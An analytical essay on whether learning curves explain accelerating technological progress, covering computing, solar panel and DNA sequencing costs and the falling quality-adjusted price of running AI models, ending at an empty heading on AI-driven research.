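Improvements in computer memory and storage slowed. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber report that the capacity of DRAM chips doubled every year and a half for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat.

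Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued Nordhaus's work to 2022 for central processors, the general-purpose chips in most computers. The time a processor needs for a single task fell more slowly after about 2005. The number of tasks it can complete in a given time kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015, because manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip. The cost of computation has kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Coyle and Hampton use prices for chips and Nordhaus uses prices for whole computers, so the two series cannot simply be joined. Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011), which he updated with the prices of computer parts until 2021, also shows a sharp slowdown.

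The long acceleration was real if the early data are roughly right, but it had stopped for these technologies by the early twenty-first century. The slowdown doesn't show which of Nagy and colleagues' curves best described the earlier period, because none of them includes a slowdown.

### Did production drive it?

Progress sped up in calendar time, which satisfies the first check for a learning-curve explanation. The other two checks require figures for cumulative production, which Nagy and colleagues did not use. They proposed instead that performance depends on the timing of innovations.

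The model assumes that an innovation has many requirements and arrives only when the last one is met. If the requirements are numerous and roughly independent, probability theory gives a standard formula for F, the chance that the innovation has arrived by a given date. The model sets the unit cost equal to −ln F. An innovation with a 1% chance of having arrived by that date has a cost of 4.6, one with a 50% chance costs 0.69, and one with a 99% chance costs 0.01. The model uses a logarithm because it assumes that the costs of independent technologies add up. The chance that two independent technologies have both arrived is the product of their separate chances, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

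Since performance is the inverse of cost, y equals −1/ln F, which is exactly the family of curves they fitted. A negative λ means there is a latest possible date by which every requirement is complete. At that date, F reaches 1, cost falls to zero and performance becomes infinite.

The derivation shows that progress can accelerate without any learning from production. But it is weak evidence that progress works this way, because it assumes the link between cost and probability. The model also doesn't predict whether λ will be negative, so λ has to be estimated from data.

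A proper test of the learning curve would need the yearly output, since the nineteenth century, of every technology that served a given function. For computing, a single series would have to cover calculators, vacuum-tube machines and microprocessors, in units that do not grow merely because the machines improve. Only parts of this data seem to exist. Estimates of the world's telecommunication capacity, which *Methodological Updates 2014* (2015) extends, begin in 1986 and measure capacity rather than equipment produced. The most useful figure is Nordhaus's estimate of how many calculating machines had been made worldwide by 1920.

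| By the end of | Calculating machines ever made |
|---|---|
| 1850 | 110 |
| 1880 | 690 |
| 1890 | 1,500 |
| 1900 | 8,200 |
| 1910 | 130,000 |
| 1920 | 910,000 |

Between 1890 and 1920, cumulative production of calculators grew about 600-fold, or 24% a year. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost should have fallen by nearly 7% a year, and by 87% over the 30 years. Yet Nordhaus found hardly any decline in the cost of computing before 1945. The median cost for devices from 1900 to 1939 was only 37% below that for devices from the late nineteenth century. His figures include operating costs, so the price of the calculators themselves may have fallen faster than the cost of computing.

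After 1945, by contrast, costs fell too fast for a learning rate of 20% to explain. At that learning rate, the 36% yearly fall in cost between 1945 and 1955 would have required cumulative production to quadruple every year. Even if electronic computers started their own learning curve with a single machine in 1945, factories would have had to make a million of them by 1955, and they made far fewer. Between 1985 and 1995, cumulative production would have had to grow tenfold every year.

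Even without a complete series, we can therefore tell that the learning curve fails the second check if experience means the number of machines built. It would also fail the third, because if cumulative production had kept growing by 24% a year after the war, the apparent learning rate would have jumped from about 2% to 77%, and the line on the chart would bend sharply downwards.

Counting units of computing power instead of machines would straighten the line, but that measure is circular, as it is for transistors. *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) shows how good such a fit can look, with a chart in which the price of a transistor falls by 35% with each doubling of the number ever made and the points lie almost perfectly on a straight line. Magee, who had compiled the long data series with Koh, nevertheless argued that production was not the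 mechanism. He thought that performance improves over time and that production rises as a result.

Magee was also sceptical that research spending explains why some technologies improve faster than others. Between 1965 and 2004, yearly research spending on integrated circuits rose from $125 million to $28 billion, while their performance improved by about 35% a year. Drug companies' spending rose even more, from $150 million to $51 billion, but he put the improvement in drugs at less than 1% a year. The comparison shows that growing effort brings very different results in different fields, though it depends on how one measures the performance of a drug. It doesn't show that chips would have improved without the money.

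The investor Steve Jurvetson offers another argument against production as the driver of progress. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), he says that the Great Depression, the world wars and various recessions had no meaningful effect on the long-term trend in computing, even though computer companies' revenue fluctuated wildly. But a few years of poor sales would hardly show up on a learning curve either, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Nordhaus's break in 1944 also suggests that the Second World War did coincide with a lasting change.

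### Each technology overtakes a slower one

The long series can accelerate even if no single technology does. Suppose three technologies start with the same performance, the first in 1900, the second in 1920 and the third in 1945. Performance doubles every eight years for the first, every four years for the second and every two years for the third. When the second one appears, the first performs nearly six times as well. The second catches up in 1940, and the third catches up with the second in 1970. The best performance available therefore doubles every eight years until 1940, every four years until 1970, and every two years after that.

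On a chart with a logarithmic axis for performance, each technology is a straight line. The records follow whichever line is highest, and this upper envelope bends upwards at each crossing. A researcher who had only the records would find a λ below 0, even though every technology in the example improved at a constant rate.

Tracking only the record holder makes this pattern likely. If technologies improve at constant rates, a newcomer that starts behind can overtake the leader only by improving faster. Slower newcomers never hold the record, so they don't appear in the series. The series therefore speeds up or stays steady unless the leading technology itself slows down and nothing replaces it in time.

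Technologies improve at such different rates that switching from one to another can accelerate progress. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists yearly improvement rates that Benson and Magee had estimated for several kinds of information technology. Transmission by electrical cable improved by about 14% a year and optical transmission by 65%, so the switch from electrical to optical transmission could have accelerated progress a great deal by itself. In storage, optical media improved by 27% a year and magnetic media by 32%, so a switch from magnetic to optical disks would not have had the same effect.

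There is reasonably good evidence that progress is steady within each technology. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* found that an exponential trend over time fitted all 28 of its areas fairly well, though none perfectly. But many of these records are shorter than those of Nagy and colleagues, and a slight acceleration is hard to detect in a short record. Jurvetson instead describes each technology's progress as an S-curve. A succession of S-curves accelerates only if new ones arrive more often or rise more steeply than the old ones.

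The history of computing only partly fits this account. The break in 1944 came as relays and vacuum tubes were replacing mechanical parts. The acceleration around 1985 came 14 years after the first microprocessor, as expected if microprocessors improved faster than the older technology but started out behind it. But transistors replaced vacuum tubes during the decades when Nordhaus found progress slowing, so not every new technology improved faster than the one it replaced.

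Learning curves may still describe progress within each technology. The cost of each would then fall at its own rate, b times g, and progress would speed up whenever a technology with a higher rate replaced the leading one. But a learning curve for vacuum tubes can't predict when transistors will arrive or how quickly they will improve. The acceleration would come from the invention of replacements, not from accumulated experience with any one product.

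## Solar panels and DNA sequencing: two sudden drops in price

Solar panels became about 75% cheaper between 2008 and 2012 without any change in their basic technology. DNA sequencing became about 95% cheaper in a single year, when laboratories switched technologies. Both drops look like acceleration on a chart of cost against time, but a learning curve explains much more of the solar drop than of the sequencing drop.

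### Solar panels stop getting cheaper, then catch up

Most solar panels use thin wafers of silicon, the material used in computer chips. Since the 1970s, the price of these panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) estimate that the cost of solar power has fallen by roughly 10% a year over the long run.

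In the mid-2000s the price stopped falling because purified silicon was scarce. Panel makers had long relied on wafers that the chip industry rejected. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, report that chip makers used more than 80% of the world's purified silicon before 2000. Panel makers' demand overtook chip makers' demand around 2006, and the price of silicon surged until new refineries opened. Buyers kept ordering panels because Germany, Spain and other countries guaranteed high prices for solar electricity. After 2008 silicon became plentiful again, just as Chinese firms were opening very large panel factories.

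The table shows the episode in round figures. The last column starts from the 2004 price and applies a learning rate of 20%.

| Year | Cumulative capacity | Price per watt | Price the learning curve predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 4 gigawatts | $4 | $4 |
| 2008 | 16 gigawatts | $4 | $2.56 |
| 2012 | 100 gigawatts | $1 | $1.42 |

A chart of price against time, with a logarithmic price axis, shows the price falling about 10% a year for decades and then staying flat for four years. Over the next four years, it falls 29% a year, much faster than before.

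The plateau and the drop also appear when price is plotted against cumulative capacity. During the plateau, capacity doubled twice but the price did not fall. During the drop, the price fell by about 41% per doubling, twice the usual rate. Over the full eight years, it fell by about 26% per doubling, close to the long-run rate.

At the old pace of 10% a year, the price would have fallen from $4 in 2008 to about $2.60 in 2012. In logarithmic terms, faster growth in production accounts for a little under a fifth of the fall beyond that. Catching up on the two doublings of the plateau accounts for a little under half, leaving more than a third unexplained. These shares are rough, since changing the 2012 price by a few cents would shift them noticeably.

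Shrinking profits probably explain part of the remainder. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that a typical panel cost $1.08 a watt to make in 2012, so manufacturers were selling at about cost or below it.

Production costs changed much more smoothly than prices. They fell from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001, or about 9% a year, and then by about 11% a year until 2012. At a learning rate of 20%, the second fall requires six doublings of cumulative capacity. Capacity did double almost exactly six times over those years, from about 1.6 gigawatts to about 100. The learning curve therefore explains nearly all of the fall in cost from 2001 to 2012. The much faster fall in prices after 2008 came mostly from the shortage and its end.

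### What made the panels cheaper

A good fit doesn't show what the "learning" consisted of. To find out, Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a panel. It adds the costs of silicon and other materials, such as glass and metal, to the costs that depend on factory size, such as labour, electricity and equipment. It then divides the total by the panel's power output, with an allowance for defective panels.

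It is hard to say how much each improvement lowered the cost of solar panels, because they all happened at once. Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. This would have saved about $11 a watt if it had come before the other improvements, when panels were still expensive, but only about $2.50 if it had come after them. Kavlak and colleagues treat all the improvements as gradual and simultaneous, which gives a saving of $5.96 a watt.

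They then sorted the improvements by cause. They attributed higher efficiency, larger wafers and less wasted silicon to research, and bigger factories and bulk buying to economies of scale. They counted only small improvements from routine production as learning by doing, mainly a rise in the share of output that was usable from 75% to 95%. They split savings on other materials equally between research and scale. Adding up their figures gives the following shares of the fall in cost.

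| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 46% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

Practice in the ordinary sense accounts for about 7% of the solar panel learning curve, one of the best known. Most of the "other" category comes from chip makers making silicon cheaper for the solar industry before 2001.

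The growing share of the fall in cost that came from larger factories matters most for the acceleration. A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. This growth accounted for 36% of the fall in cost after 2001. Manufacturers build such large factories only when they expect enormous sales, so this is one way that a boom in production lowers costs. It is hard to repeat, because another increase by the same factor would require single factories to make about 75 gigawatts of panels a year, equal to three quarters of the world's total solar capacity in 2012.

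Silicon cost $36 a kilogram in 2001 and $26 in 2012, a drop that explains only 3% of the fall in panel costs between those years. The silicon shortage delayed the fall in panel prices but had little effect on what panels cost by 2012.

The shares depend on several judgements. Kavlak and colleagues credit the reduction in silicon waste entirely to research, but routine production may also have helped. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet, which used a different cost equation, attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to factory size, compared with 8% in Kavlak and colleagues' study. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects more broadly that their method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. A cost equation can show how much money bigger wafers saved, but not whether anyone would have made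 them without such encounters.

Kavlak and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in cost came from policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed electricity prices. These policies encourage firms to build bigger factories, gain more practice and do more research. If firms did half of the effective research, the policies caused 60% of the fall. If research by firms achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the share is still roughly a third. This range is similar to the wartime estimates of the share of cost reductions caused by production, although the method is entirely different.

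### Forecasting solar costs

Way and colleagues forecast solar costs with the version of Wright's law that Lafond and colleagues had tested on about 50 technologies. They assumed a path for future production and simulated many paths for cost. In their scenario of a fast move away from fossil fuels, solar power keeps growing rapidly for about a decade, then slows to 2% a year, and costs fall more slowly too. They give a 95% probability that a megawatt-hour of solar power will cost between about $2 and $40 by 2050 in this scenario.

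The models that inform climate policy had projected a much slower fall in cost. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year makes a technology 23% cheaper, while 15% a year makes it 80% cheaper.

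Many of these models already contained a learning curve, but they also included demand feedback, which could grow implausibly strong. To restrain it, the modellers limited how fast solar power could spread and set a minimum for its cost. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such minimums and leave them out. They avoid runaway feedback by choosing the path of production themselves, so their method can estimate the costs that would follow from an assumed acceleration in production, but it can't predict whether production will accelerate.

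Even an unrestricted learning curve would probably have underestimated the fall in costs. Capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 700 in 2020, or by a third each year. At a learning rate of 20%, costs should have fallen by about 9% a year. They fell faster, partly because 2010 was in the middle of the drop that followed the silicon shortage. However, Way and colleagues note that a forecast for 2020 that other researchers made in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the models' projections.

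Panels have kept getting cheaper since. GlobeChart's *Solar PV Costs*, an anonymous compilation, gives a price of about $0.10 a watt for immediate delivery in 2024, compared with Max Roser's figure of $0.38 for 2019. Capacity had grown to about 2,000 gigawatts by then, so at a learning rate of 20% the price would have fallen only to about $0.25. The two sources don't match well, since GlobeChart's price for 1976 is $76 and Roser's is $106. Chinese factories could also make far more panels in 2024 than the world was buying, and many sold at a loss, so the fall in price overstated the progress, as it had during the glut of 2012.

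### DNA sequencing changes its method

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing DNA at the laboratories it funded and reported it as the cost of one human-sized genome.

| Date | Cost per genome | Average yearly fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | 95% |
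| October 2011 | $7,700 | 72% |
| May 2022 | $525 | 22% |

Before 2008, sequencing was already getting cheaper slightly faster than computer chips. The cost then fell about 920-fold in four years. Since 2011 it has fallen more slowly than it did before the drop, and very unevenly. A genome cost about $4,000 in January 2015 and about $1,200 that October. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large British laboratory, reports a cost of around $500 by 2022. Sequencing is the usual example of an extremely rapid fall in cost, but *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that AI prices have fallen about four times as fast.

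The data up to October 2007 are for a method that Frederick Sanger devised in the 1970s. Machines using this method separate copies of a DNA fragment by length inside hair-thin tubes, and read one fragment at a time in each tube. From January 2008, the laboratories' figures are for a new generation of machines. The most successful type fixes millions of fragments to a glass surface, extends them all by one chemical letter at a time, and photographs the surface after each step. Because it reads the fragments in parallel, the cost of running the machine is spread over millions of them.

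Most of the new machines read only 75 to 150 letters in a row, while the old ones read 500 to 600. Short stretches are harder to fit together, so a laboratory has to read each part of the genome more times. NHGRI assumes an average of 6 readings for the old method and 30 for the most common new machines. For a genome of 3 billion letters, that meant reading 18 billion letters before the change and 90 billion after it. From October 2007 to October 2008, the cost of reading a million letters fell 104-fold, from about $397 to $3.81. Because each genome now required reading five times as many letters, the cost per genome fell 21-fold.

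### Why one learning curve can't explain the drop

At a learning rate of 20%, a 21-fold fall in cost requires 13.6 doublings of cumulative production, so the world would have had to sequence about 12,500 times as much DNA in one year as in all earlier years together. Even at a learning rate of 40%, cumulative production would have had to grow about 60-fold in that year.

No production figures are good enough to draw the learning curve for DNA sequencing. Measuring production by the number of DNA letters read would also be circular, like counting transistors, because a better machine reads more letters for the same money.

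The more basic problem is that experience with the old machines did not produce the new ones. A laboratory that had run its glass tubes for twenty years had learned a great deal about preparing samples, but not how to photograph millions of fragments at once. LED lighting likewise needed a new material, gallium nitride, as the LessWrong post on Moore's, Wright's and Arrow's laws points out, and a century of making filament bulbs had not produced it.

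The new method may well have had its own learning curve. Between October 2008 and October 2011, the cost fell another 44-fold while the general approach stayed the same. At a learning rate of 40%, that drop would require cumulative production to double 7.4 times, growing about 170-fold. Such growth is possible in three years for a technology that starts from almost nothing. The later slowdown also fits, because doublings take longer once the total is large. But without production data, this explanation is only plausible. Engineers were also redesigning the machines throughout, and the slowdown could be due as much to weak competition.

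The NHGRI series also makes the change look more abrupt than it was. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencing machines, dates the first of the new generation to 2005 and says that a genome cost around $1 million on an early model. The drop in 2008 marks when NHGRI's laboratories switched to the new machines, about three years after the first one appeared. The series also leaves out the cost of developing new technology, so it doesn't measure the full cost of the improvement.

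The decline may be speeding up again. Illumina says sequencing a genome cost $1,000 in 2015 and about $200 in 2025, a fall of about 15% a year. In February 2026 its rival Element Biosciences announced a machine that sequences a genome for $100, according to Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe to toe with gene sequencing giant Illumina* (2026). Another competitor, Ultima Genomics (2026), announced a $60 genome in October 2026.

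These prices can't simply be used to extend the NHGRI series from $525. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that the "$1,000 genome" covered only the chemicals. NHGRI also counts labour, administration, equipment and the first stage of data processing. If a maker's price covers only chemicals, a laboratory that pays $60 for them may still spend several times that per genome.

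### How wrong would a forecaster have been?

Suppose a forecaster in 2008 had known that the world would have 100 gigawatts of solar panels by 2012. Starting from $4 a watt and assuming a learning rate of 20%, they would have predicted a price of about $2.20, more than twice the actual price of $1. A forecaster who recognised that the silicon shortage was temporary, and so started from the 2004 price, would have predicted about $1.40. Forecasters could use the learning curve to predict that prices would fall faster as production accelerated, but only if they knew about that acceleration.

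In October 2007, a forecaster who extended the trend in sequencing costs would have predicted about $1.3 million per genome for October 2011, about 170 times the actual cost. Knowing how many genomes laboratories would sequence would not have corrected the forecast, because the old machines' learning curve did not indicate that a different method would replace them. A better clue was that machines already on the market could sequence a genome for around $1 million while NHGRI's laboratories were still paying $7 million.

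## The price of running AI models

AI companies charge by the token for running a trained model. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Many recent models generate long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. The price of an answer is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and either can change. This price is separate from the cost of training the model.

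New models replace old ones every few months, so a measure of price has to hold quality fixed. Two studies from 2026 did this in different ways. One found that prices fall by about 92% a year, and the other found about 40%.

### The cheapest way to reach a given score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, using any model on sale at the time. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023, the price has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or a factor of about 13 per year. The yearly factor was 7 to 10 for the games and 16 to 19 for mathematics.

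In their summary of the study, Roodman and Bye give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. At the start of 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question. The price had fallen 725-fold, or at least 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

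Part of the fall probably came from a single price cut. Luna went on sale in July 2026 at $6 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. Three weeks later OpenAI cut the price to $1.20. $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens at the launch price, which is very little for a hard exam question, and up to 333 at the new price. If the example uses the new price, the cut accounts for a factor of five, and without it the fall would have been 145-fold.

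Roodman and Bye also estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. The halving times below assume that these ratios compare slopes on a logarithmic chart.

| Technology | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 3 months |
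| DNA sequencing | 13 months |
| Computing | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 5 years |
| Electricity, in the century up to 1973 | 15 years |

The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the study tracks the price of each performance level from soon after a model first reaches it, when prices fall fastest. At first the price falls by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the logarithmic rate of decline slows linearly over those two years, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second.

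So for any fixed level of performance, progress slows. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A learning curve would also produce a slowdown, since use of a new product doubles quickly at first and more slowly later. The price data alone can't separate these explanations.

### Has the fall sped up since 2021?

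If the price falls 13-fold every year, progress is steady rather than accelerating. Early evidence suggests the yearly factor has not risen much. In 2024 the investment firm a16z estimated that the price of matching GPT-3's performance had fallen 1,000-fold in three years, or 10-fold a year. The price of reaching a higher score, which GPT-4 first achieved in March 2023, had fallen 62-fold, or at least 10-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 13-fold a year is about 11% faster than 10-fold, and the two estimates use different benchmarks and methods. Roodman and Bye say coarser evidence suggests that the price has fallen at about the same rate, 13-fold a year, since November 2021.

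In an earlier study of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with the fastest drops in the most recent year. This doesn't establish that the decline is accelerating, because the later study found that the price of a given performance level always falls fastest when the level is new. A sample with many new levels will therefore show a rapid recent fall even if each level gets cheaper along the same path as the one before it. To detect acceleration, researchers would have to compare price falls at the same age, such as the first-year fall for a level reached in 2023 and for one reached in 2025.

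CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, makes the strongest claim of acceleration. It uses Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task and finds that a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. The post appeared less than three weeks after the Luna price cut, which alone would turn a sixfold yearly fall into a thirtyfold one at any performance level where Luna was the cheapest choice.

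### A price index for the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines how prices change across a market, as a national statistics office would. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software prices with a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month and averages the changes.

Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens. A year later it launches an equally good one for $2 and keeps the old one at $10. A customer who switches pays 80% less, but a matched-model index shows no change because neither product's price has changed since it went on sale.

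A hedonic index avoids this problem by estimating how price depends on quality. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated the capability of 782 models from their benchmark scores. The index comes from an equation in which the logarithm of a model's price depends on its capability and the month. The effect of the month is the change in price at constant capability.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%. The matched-model index fell by only 7% a year. The average posted price rose by about 7% a year, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

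Zhu's first version, from August 2026, reported a faster decline of 0.73 a year in logarithms (52%), compared with about 0.10 for the matched-model method. The revised version excludes prices from August 2026 because they came from a different source. It also withdraws an earlier result on the price per completed task because the data are compatible with either a rise or a fall.

The size of the decline also depends on which tests measure capability. There are signs that some models were trained on the questions in six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Removing those six hardly changes the ranking of the models but lowers the estimated decline to between 29 and 32% a year, because the index depends on how far apart the models are. The same problem could affect Epoch's figures, since a cheap model trained on a test's questions may appear to match a more capable one.

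### Why the two studies disagree

A 13-fold fall is 2.56 in natural logarithms, five times Zhu's 0.51. One reason is that Epoch follows the cheapest model at each level, while Zhu's index gives an expensive model that few people buy as much weight as a cheap, popular one.

This explains less of the gap than one might expect. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. It fell by 37% a year for models better than the January 2025 median, and by 57% a year, still only a 2.3-fold fall, for models above the cutoff for that month's top quarter. But many models on sale in January 2025 had already passed these thresholds, so much of the early, rapid decline in prices had probably already happened.

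The number of tokens per answer probably matters more. If the price per token halves and a model needs a fifth as many tokens to reach the same score, the price per answer falls to a tenth, but an index of token prices shows only the halving. Epoch's figure includes both changes, as well as savings from choosing a lower reasoning setting. Zhu could not properly measure the change in tokens per answer, because the token counts all date from July or August 2026 and the prices per task cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in Epoch's data.

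The estimated fall also depends on the choice of models. For 56 models with data on customer use in 2025, Zhu's method gives a 7-fold yearly fall in price per token. Weighting the models by use raises this to about 21-fold, close to Epoch's range. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but it suggests that prices fell much faster for heavily used models than for the average listing.

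Epoch's 13-fold figure therefore applies to a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model and whose tasks resemble exam questions. One of Roodman and Bye's readers objected that real work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result. The cost of these steps may fall much more slowly than the price of the model's answers.

### Tokens served as a measure of experience

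A learning curve for running AI models would relate the cost per token to the total number of tokens that companies have ever served. Companies publish only scattered figures for this. Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* reports that Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2025 and more than 980 trillion by the summer. In October, Google announced 1,300 trillion. Its monthly volume had grown 2.7-fold in about five months, a rate of elevenfold a year, but the rate after the summer was only two- to threefold a year. Tunguz also quotes Microsoft as saying that it served over 100 trillion tokens in one quarter through its Foundry service, five times as many as a year earlier.

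Computing capacity is the best available guide to AI use in 2026. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Use could have grown faster than capacity if companies switched to smaller models, which produce more tokens on the same chips.

So cumulative use has probably grown five- to tenfold a year. If it grows at a steady rate, Wright's law gives the learning rate needed to explain a given fall in price.

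| Yearly growth in cumulative use | Learning rate needed for a 13-fold yearly fall | Learning rate needed for a 40% yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 67% | 20% |
| 10-fold | 54% | 14% |
| 100-fold | 32% | 7% |
| 2,900-fold | 20% | 4% |

At a typical learning rate of 20%, a 13-fold fall in price takes 11.5 doublings of cumulative use. For prices to fall that much every year, cumulative use would have to grow about 2,900-fold a year, and no published figure is close to that. If cumulative use grew tenfold a year, the learning rate would have to be about 54%, far above the 5 to 40% that covers most industries.

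Counting tokens also makes this test too lenient. The Decoder, a technology news site, argues that Google's token count mostly reflects computing effort and grows faster than actual use. A model that reasons for 5,000 tokens before answering a question adds far more to the total than one that answers the same question in 100. As with transistors, the quantity on the horizontal axis grows partly because the technology changes. If actual use grew less than tenfold, the required learning rate would be above 54%.

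Zhu's slower decline seems to fit a learning curve much better, but the details don't support learning as the explanation. With fivefold growth in use, the decline requires a learning rate of exactly the typical 20%. But if serving tokens made models cheaper to run, the prices of models already on sale should have fallen as their use accumulated, and they fell by only 7% a year. Companies may have kept the savings as profit instead of lowering prices. However, the hedonic index also stopped falling in early 2026, while the capacity to run AI models was still growing quickly.

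The demand feedback that could make progress accelerate also looks weak. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks what American businesses pay for AI. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports from Ramp's data that the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026, although prices were falling. If lower prices were the only change, this drop would imply a demand elasticity below 1, while acceleration at a 20% learning rate requires an elasticity above 3.1. One month is weak evidence, especially because firms had just begun to steer employees away from expensive models. CatalystNeuro expects cheaper AI to increase total spending over time, but that would only imply an elasticity above 1, which could still be below 3.1.

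### What made AI cheaper

Some of the savings do come from experience with running models. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes several such savings. Engineers study records of customers' requests to find where chips sit idle, then spread the work more evenly. They store the results of computations on text that a program sends repeatedly. They also use a small "draft" model to propose several tokens at once, which the main model checks in parallel faster than it could write them one by one.

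OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, helped make two improvements. Rewriting the code that runs on the chips cut the cost of serving by 20%, and a better draft model made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these gains don't overlap, together they make a model about 1.4 times cheaper to run. OpenAI says that spreading the work more evenly also brought dramatic savings, but it gives no figure for them.

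Cheaper chips would lower prices even if companies learned nothing about serving models. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year over the long run, which accounts for a factor of 1.5 in a 13-fold yearly price fall and leaves nearly 9-fold to other causes. Chips could account for most of Zhu's 40% fall, a factor of only 1.7. They may contribute more, because the same Epoch AI page gives 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity but 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents. Newer chips have better memory and faster connections, which matter a great deal for running large models.

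Much of the rest probably comes from smaller models. A smaller model does fewer calculations for each token. A company can also train it on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, so that it reproduces much of the larger model's performance at a fraction of the running cost. Distillation depends on past work too, because the company needs a good large model to copy. But it doesn't depend on the kind of experience that a learning curve describes, since the company can generate the outputs itself without serving customers. Small models did much to lower Zhu's index. Its largest monthly drop came in September 2025, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini together accounted for nearly two thirds of it. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini accounted for almost all of another drop that May.

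Competition can lower prices even when costs stay the same. OpenAI attributed its July 2026 price cuts to greater efficiency, but the cuts differed widely between models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, the mid-sized model, and no change for Sol. A general fall in serving costs would have made all three cheaper to run. The 1.4-fold saving from the two measured improvements is also much smaller than Luna's fivefold price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, and that cheap Chinese models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure to justify their prices.

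A learning curve could not have produced the Luna price cut. At a learning rate of 20%, a fivefold price cut requires cumulative use to grow about 150-fold. Even if only Luna's own use counts as experience, three weeks of steady use adds up to 21 times the first day's total.

The average price paid also depends on which models customers choose. According to Ramp's data, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell by 41% between March and early September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents, because of both price cuts and a move to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% to 45% within about a month. Savings from accepting a weaker model are not evidence of technical progress.

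Another of Roodman and Bye's readers, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to run large losses, so prices may have fallen partly because companies subsidise their customers. Subsidies could distort the figures for any single year, but they explain a long decline less convincingly, because a company can't keep widening the gap between price and cost forever. Suppose the price of GPT-3's level of performance had started at twice the cost of providing it and ended at a tenth of that cost. That change would explain a 20-fold fall in price. The cost itself would still have had to fall 50-fold to produce the 1,000-fold drop a16z measured over three years.

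## AI research: what happens when AI does the improving

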